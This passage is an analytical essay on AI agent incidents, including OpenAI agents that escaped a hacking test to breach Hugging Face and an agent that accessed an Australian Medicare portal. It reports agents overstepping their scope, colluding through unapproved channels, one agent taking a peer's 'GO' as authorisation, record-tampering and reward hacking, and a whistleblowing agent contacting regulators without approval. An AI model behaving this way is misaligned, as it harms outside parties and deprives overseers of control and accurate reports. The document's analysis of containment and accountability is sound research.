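Bouke's audit covers 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 13 of them, the report states that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a person for help. Five reports don't mention stopping. In the other four incidents, the agent stopped, tried to stop or appealed to outsiders.

Six incidents involved a task that the agent could not complete within its limits. In four of them, the agent continued anyway. In the fifth, it stopped only after breaking into someone else's system, and in the sixth, it tried to give up but couldn't. In two of the 13 incidents where the agent continued, an approved way to succeed was available, so impossible tasks don't explain every case.

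The figure of six is less certain than the 13. A second reader, working independently, agreed with the first about stopping in 77 per cent of the incidents but about feasibility in only 55 per cent. In nearly all the disagreements about feasibility, one reader inferred an answer from the report and the other recorded it as unknown. Nine incidents are still recorded as unknown, so the true number of impossible tasks could be well above six.

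In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope action to take effect. The other two were experiments designed so that nothing could leave the test environment. An unintended or poorly controlled internet connection contributed to 19 of the incidents. These proportions probably exaggerate how often safeguards fail, because blocked attempts rarely become public.

Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a live database in July 2025 (apparently the Replit case), occurred in ordinary deployment. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. But Bouke included an incident only if a developer, an evaluator or a public body had reported on it. The PocketOS deletion, which became known through a customer's account, isn't on the list. The audit is therefore better evidence of what agents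 do in tests than of how often they overstep in ordinary deployment.

### The ratio of 47

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had between them solved all but 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. During the incident, agents that were supposed to work separately shared notes through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

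If the agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47 per cent) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1 per cent). Bouke divides the first share by the second to get a ratio of about 47. The number of tasks discussed doesn't affect the ratio because it cancels out.

The ratio means that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear in the unapproved discussion. It doesn't mean that agents working on never-solved tasks were 47 times as likely to break into Hugging Face, since discussing a task is a much milder act, or that each attempt was 47 times as risky. An agent stops making attempts once it solves its task but may continue for days if it can't, so part of the gap reflects the greater number of attempts, as the hazard formula would predict. A task that no model has solved may also be very hard but not impossible.

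OpenAI found a related pattern when it varied how long the agents could reason. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that almost no agents used the unapproved channel at the three lowest of seven reasoning-effort settings, and about 7 per cent did at the highest. Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Bouke also describes a study that found no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs, whether the model reasoned a little or a lot. In that study, the tasks were feasible and the software blocked forbidden actions.

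### Agents that stopped, or tried to

Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills. It stopped each time after identifying the target as real. An internal research model at Anthropic also ended its attack after identifying that it was on the real internet. But the model continued in most of Anthropic's reruns of the episode, so the original outcome may have been luck.

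An agent's behavior can make it seem less willing to stop than it is. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used a command to abandon its task, but a fault in the test setup kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times and later broke into real third-party systems. Under Bouke's model, this counts as being willing to stop but having no means of doing so. The report on this incident is the only one of the 22 that includes whether the agent had a way to stop.

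Some of the OpenAI agents refused to take part in the intrusion. A few called it unethical or out of bounds and left the shared discussion, and some took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. Another agent paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. In terms of the off-switch game, the first agent did defer, but to a fellow agent that had no authority to make the decision.

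The opposite problem appeared in a test of Claude 4 models, where an agent that suspected wrongdoing contacted regulators and the media without its operator's approval. Bouke classes this as an out-of-scope action, although the agent was trying to involve people.

### Resistance, persistence or poor containment

According to Bouke, a United Nations scientific panel treated the Hugging Face case as an early warning of a loss of human control. That description fits best if the agents were resisting correction, that is, acting to prevent people from stopping or changing them. Some evidence supports this. In early July, OpenAI's staff removed the agents' shared channel, and agents set up another within days. Agents also tried to erase or alter records of their cheating. In the UK incident, the agent disguised its earlier activity after someone challenged it.

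Most of this evidence has a less alarming explanation. The agents that built the new channel may not have known that people had removed the old one. The agents that altered records were trying to fool the automatic grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents, a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade, was designed to study resistance to shutdown. The agent in that experiment carried on although its task was feasible, but the effects stayed inside the test environment.

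Plain persistence explains more of the evidence. On this reading, the agents kept trying to finish tasks they couldn't complete by approved means, but had no objection to being stopped. This would explain why the unsolved tasks dominated the discussion, why some agents stopped or tried to, and why GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag a task for a person. OpenAI's account lists impossible tasks and persistence among the causes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that this seems to have motivated the cheating.

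But persistence doesn't explain why agents continued when an approved route was available, or when they already had the answer. In those cases, the agents seem to have been pursuing the reward itself, based on their understanding of the grader. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded unapproved ways of completing tasks, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. So an impossible task may have triggered a habit the agents had already learned.

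A third explanation is that the operators were at fault for failing to contain the agents. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents misusing the internal network during ExploitGym. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

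Nearly all of the harm probably could not have happened without poor containment, which is the easiest cause to fix. As in the UK incident, though, poor containment doesn't explain why the agents targeted outsiders. OpenAI had also isolated its test from the internet, and the agents relied partly on previously unknown weaknesses. The hundredfold drop makes it hard to separate the effect of the agents' inclinations from that of their surroundings, because instructions to stay within bounds change both what an agent attempts and what it can achieve.

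The evidence that agents persist in weakly controlled environments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they resist correction. This only partly supports the incentive argument, which implies that an agent pursuing a goal will treat anything in its way as an obstacle, including people's attempts to stop it. The agents did treat access rules and network barriers as obstacles. There is much less evidence so far that they treat attempts to stop them the same way, partly because people seldom tried to stop them while they were working. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, an explicit order not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5. In Anthropic's reruns of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the model stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

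An agent can be dangerous without resisting correction, however. Hugging Face would have lost the same data whether the agents wanted to avoid being stopped or merely failed to stop. The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. An agent that merely fails to stop needs a feasible task, a limit on its attempts and a working way to give up. None of these would be enough for an agent that tried to keep people from switching it off.

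### Institutions that resist correction

Officials resisted the correction of Robodebt by ignoring tribunal rulings, though the software itself did nothing to prevent it. Among software, only a goal-seeking system has a reason to avoid correction. But institutions also pursue goals and may lose money and reputation when they are corrected, so an account of harm that considers only software is too narrow. Robodebt's officials resisted more deliberately and for far longer than any agent in Bouke's audit.

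This history shows a limit of the off-switch game. The person who holds the switch decides according to their own interests, and the machine learns to serve those interests. If Robodebt's officials had supervised a perfectly deferential agent, it would have let them decide whether to keep sending notices for false debts, and they would have continued. The benefits office might likewise approve the letter to the claimant's sister because it brings in money. Deference protects the people an agent affects only if its supervisor cares about them or answers to someone who does.

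Once a developer decides to act, though, it can withdraw or retrain all copies of a model together, because they share the same weights, the numbers set by training. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used the research model's family and had locked away the weights. Six days later it found one more version still running and shut that down too. An agency, by contrast, has to retrain or replace thousands of officials one by one to change how they behave, and some may carry on as before.

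An agent resembles a static system in this respect, since the Australian government could also have switched off income averaging everywhere at once. But a developer can't test a retrained agent as fully as an office can test a corrected formula, because the agent may still find a new way around an obstacle. A developer also can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar hacking skills soon. Training can spread a fault as widely as a repair, because if it rewards an agent for getting around a broken task, every copy of the resulting model starts with that habit.

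## How soon harm is noticed and who answers for it

An operator can switch a system off only after noticing that something is wrong, and the people it harmed can seek redress only from someone they can identify. Chan and colleagues predicted that agents would cause delayed and diffuse harms, which are hard to notice and hard to trace to whoever is responsible. So far the clearest examples of such harms come from static systems. But in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks.

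### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs the site, is the new name of the department that ran Robodebt.

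OpenAI later told the agency that the model had run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without using an account or password. The model had read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, deleted anything, or set up a way to get back in.

The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June (dates here are Australian), and the site kept working. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs, and its security team had documented the episode by 12 August. Four weeks later, OpenAI told Services Australia by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived on 10 September, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September,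 88 days after the agent got in.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made it public, on 23 September according to Martin (2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*) and on 24 September according to Bouke. He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney the following week (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

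Security researchers dispute whether the agent hacked anything. Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But Martin's news outlet found, from archived copies of the site, that the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may only have followed those directions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, because creating a file on a server goes beyond opening a page. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which could settle the question.

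On either account, the agent's freedom to choose its method mattered, because a program written to download published statistics would not have searched for other files. The harm seems to have been small. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists the agency as a harmed party, but it mainly lost the privacy of some internal files and the staff time spent investigating.

### Six cases compared

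In the table below, "detection" means someone noticed the system doing damage, and "attribution" means the public could connect the damage to a particular system and its operator.

| Case | Start | Time to detection | Time to public attribution | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (static) | 2015 | Up to a year; staff objected in early 2016 | One to two years; press reports in December 2016 | Benefit recipients |
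| MiDAS (static) | October 2013 | About two years; claimants sued in 2015 | Two to three years; state review in 2016 | Benefit claimants |
| Knight Capital (static) | 1 August 2012 | Minutes | Same day | The operator |
| PocketOS (agent) | 24 April 2026 | Ten minutes at most | One day | The operator and its customers |
| Hugging Face (agent) | July 2026 | Days | Five days after the victim's disclosure on 16 July | An outside company |
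| Statistics portal (agent) | 18 June 2026 | 54 days | About 14 weeks | An outside agency |

The two benefit systems harmed people for years, while the agents' harmful actions took between nine seconds and several days. The public also learned much sooner who ran the agents. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from Chan and colleagues' prediction, because the slow, scattered harms came from software that pursued no goal.

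Six cases are too few to show that the type of system explains how soon harm is noticed, and Knight Capital counts against that explanation. Its router was static, yet staff noticed the damage as quickly as people at PocketOS did. Speed seems to depend more on whether something visibly breaks and whether the operator is losing money. Knight was losing its own money, and PocketOS had customers waiting for cars. The Australian government expected to gain from the debts Robodebt raised, and the statistics portal kept working normally after the agent had been there.

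The Hugging Face case contained both kinds of harm. Hugging Face noticed an attack on its own servers and stopped it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, which could be true even if the discovery came late. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read the other two. OpenAI found these intrusions in its own review, and the account owners might never have noticed them.

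In Robodebt, the main delay came after the harm was detected. Almost three years passed between the press reports of December 2016 and the government's decision to stop relying on averaging alone. That is about ten times as long as the portal affair lasted, from the agent's entry to the prime minister's announcement.

Bouke's audit gives the month of both the event and its disclosure for 19 of its 22 agent incidents. The median gap is three months, and the longest is 11 months, for an agent that uploaded files to public sites so it could cite them. In May, OpenAI's agents turned a dormant public wiki into a message board where they traded tips on cheating in tests, and Fortune (2026) reported on it in September. So "within days or weeks" describes the most dramatic agent incidents better than the record as a whole. Some developers may have known long before they told anyone, but Bouke found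 that most reports of incidents in evaluations omit the date of detection.

### Slow harms that may be missing from the records

Agents may also be causing slow harms that no incident record contains. Suppose the benefits office's agent persuades 4,000 people to each pay $30 they don't owe, for a total of $120,000. Few would dispute $30, and the office would notice only that it had collected more money that month. Incident databases are designed for events with a date and an identifiable victim, so even someone who suspected the pattern might not know how to report it.

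Early records also overstate the proportion of harms that are sudden, because slow harms take longer to notice. Suppose people had used agents widely for one year, and the agents had caused 100 sudden harms and 100 slow harms every month. If each sudden harm came to light after a week, the records would now contain about 1,177 of the 1,200. If each slow harm came to light at a random point within four years of starting, the records would contain only 150, because the average slow harm would be six months old and have a 6/48, or 12.5 per cent, chance of having been noticed. Almost nine in ten recorded harms would be sudden, although the two kinds were equally common. Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the AIDS epidemic, when the cases they could count were mostly those with short incubation periods.

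Slow harms often become public only because someone forces an institution to release records. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes a current example from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Since January 2026, Medicare patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, may use AI in their reviews, and earn money from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

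Between January and March, the federal agency in charge warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. The public saw those letters only on 27 October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for them. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages showed widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. The group is a party to the lawsuit, but the agency's warnings support its concern. The harm looks similar to Robodebt's, in that software helps to process individual cases and the losses fall on many separate people.

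A private company that used agents to collect debts would not have to answer a public-records request, so the lack of recorded slow harms from agents is weak evidence that such harms are rare. It is no evidence that they are common either, but the continuity view doesn't depend on their being common, because static systems have already caused slow harms.

### What agents leave behind

Agents leave better evidence than static systems in one respect. A scoring system usually records its inputs, its outputs and the rule it applied. An agent's log can contain every action it took, including failed attempts, and notes about what it was trying to do. This allowed OpenAI to find the portal episode weeks later, although nothing had broken and nobody had complained. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency advises organisations to log agents' actions and their outcomes, set up alerts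 for unauthorised behaviour and keep a way of interrupting agents as they work (ASD, 2026).

But a log is useful only to someone who has it and knows what to look for. A search for break-ins, for example, would miss a polite letter to a claimant's sister. An outsider could check Robodebt's rule against one recipient's payslips, but a person affected by an agent usually can't see its log or reproduce what it did. An agent may also hide what it did, as some did in the July incidents. Bouke points out that concealment makes both blocked and successful attempts look rarer than they are, so a log that shows no problems can be misleading.

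### Tracing an agent to its owner

Robodebt's recipients knew at once who was demanding their money, because the department's name was on the letter, but they couldn't see the calculation. Hugging Face, by contrast, could reconstruct what the attacker was doing but couldn't tell who was running it. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's test only when their separate investigations converged.

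Chocron and colleagues explain that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees messages, network traffic and damage, but not which company's model is behind them. The hosting company has logs linked to customers' accounts, but doesn't see what the agent does in the outside world. Investigators can already combine this evidence for a single incident, but Chocron and colleagues worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them one at a time.

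Their 2026 proposal relies on a canary, a distinctive signal planted where the agent will read it. Suppose the claimant's sister gets threatening messages from an unknown sender. An authorised body, such as the police, could help her include an unusual reference code in her reply. If the agent passes her reply to its model, the code enters the vendor's log. The authorised body then gives the vendor the code and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its log for the code to find the account. In tests with operators who weren't trying to evade detection, the method worked almost perfectly.

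A malicious operator could filter out strange codes or reword every message before the model sees it. For these cases the proposal uses features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its job. A single feature would match many innocent sessions, so the authority has to combine several. If each feature appears in one session in 20, independently of the others, an innocent session has a 1 in 8,000 chance of matching three features and a 1 in 3.2 million chance of matching five. Among 100,000 innocent sessions in the time window, about 12 would match three features and almost certainly none would match five.

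The method has large gaps. It can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private computers, and it works only if the vendor keeps logs and searches them honestly and the agent is still reading new material. Hugging Face could perhaps have planted a canary during an attack that lasted days, if it had known which vendors to ask. Services Australia could not have, because it didn't know an agent was there. The proposal also gives authorities a way to search private conversations, so Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate, limit and record every request.

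Human attackers are hard to trace too. With agents, though, the owner may be as surprised by the harm as the victim is, so even an honest owner may not come forward.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Even when people know whose agent it was, they still have to decide whether its owner is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make this harder. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that nobody programmed or could have predicted. Nobody appears to be responsible in that case, because it seems unfair to blame the maker and makes no sense to blame the machine.

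Robodebt had no such gap, since officials chose the rule and received warnings about it. The agent incidents come closer to having one. AISI didn't foresee that an agent would invent people to pressure a software maintainer. But an operator can often foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act, just as a dog's owner can expect a bite without knowing who will be bitten. After the incidents of July 2026, a developer that tests hacking agents with a poorly controlled internet connection can hardly call an attack on outsiders unforeseeable. A gap remains when an operator takes sensible precautions and the agent still finds a harmful method nobody had considered. Even then, a legislature can make the operator pay without blaming it, as many legal systems do with the owners of dangerous animals.

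In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle to accountability, the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a computer system, and often none of them knew about, intended or controlled everything that led to the harm. Robodebt is a good example, as it involved two departments, several ministers and a misled Ombudsman. Nissenbaum also listed blaming the computer as an obstacle.

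Agents can divide responsibility among more companies. At PocketOS, the model, the coding tool and the hosting came from three other companies. A royal commission could question everyone involved in Robodebt, but customers who lost their bookings would have to untangle the contracts of four companies. Responsibility is easier to assign when a single developer runs a test. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion, by Bouke's account, but their number did not spread the responsibility, because OpenAI had trained them, set their task and built the environment they escaped from.

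### Calling an agent "rogue"

The consultant Brinsa argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a disobedient employee and draws attention away from the people who gave it access. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, but it used only the access its token gave it. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who decides matters such as whether a product asks for confirmation, from the business that supplies credentials and the user who makes the request. A user's innocent request can cause harm because of choices the developer and the business made earlier.

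Chan and colleagues anticipated this worry and replied that recognising a system's agency neither removes nor shifts human responsibility for the harm it causes. They use "agency" to describe how a system behaves, and people still decide to build it and put it to work. Their reply is convincing, so the worry doesn't count against the novelty view, even though that view depends on saying that agents choose their own means. The reply can also be taken further, because an operator who knows that an agent will look for ways around obstacles has more reason to restrict its access than the owner of a program that follows a fixed list.

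California law now also rejects this excuse. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone sued for developing, modifying or using AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. If a private debt collector's AI agent wrote to the claimant's sister in California, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still say that it had taken reasonable care and that no one could have expected the letter. Defendants could therefore still raise Matthias's gap by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

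Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), goes further and objects to describing AI systems as actors at all. According to Brinsa, Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that in past cases where AI companies blamed a system for escaping human control, its logs showed that it had followed instructions. He plans to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its powers over companies that don't report data breaches might also cover AI developers.

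These remarks created no new rule, and Ferguson's record suggests that he wouldn't hold model makers liable for everything their products do. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

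Ferguson agrees with Chan and colleagues that people remain responsible, but his description of the facts is less accurate than theirs. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking tasks, but nobody told them to break into Hugging Face. An investigator who assumes that a tool does only what it is told will look for a bad instruction and might overlook the training that rewarded unapproved methods.

Who is liable for the summer's intrusions is still unclear. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that the law would be clear if a person had done the same thing, but that no one could yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does it. One difficulty is that criminal hacking laws usually require that someone intended the access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and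 privacy laws might apply, and Martin reported that the Australian government might refer the portal case to the federal police.

In a civil claim for negligence, a court would consider whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the claimant wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The court could take into account that staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. In the portal case, it could also consider that OpenAI emailed Services Australia four weeks after recording the episode, although Services Australia would have to show that the delay increased its losses.
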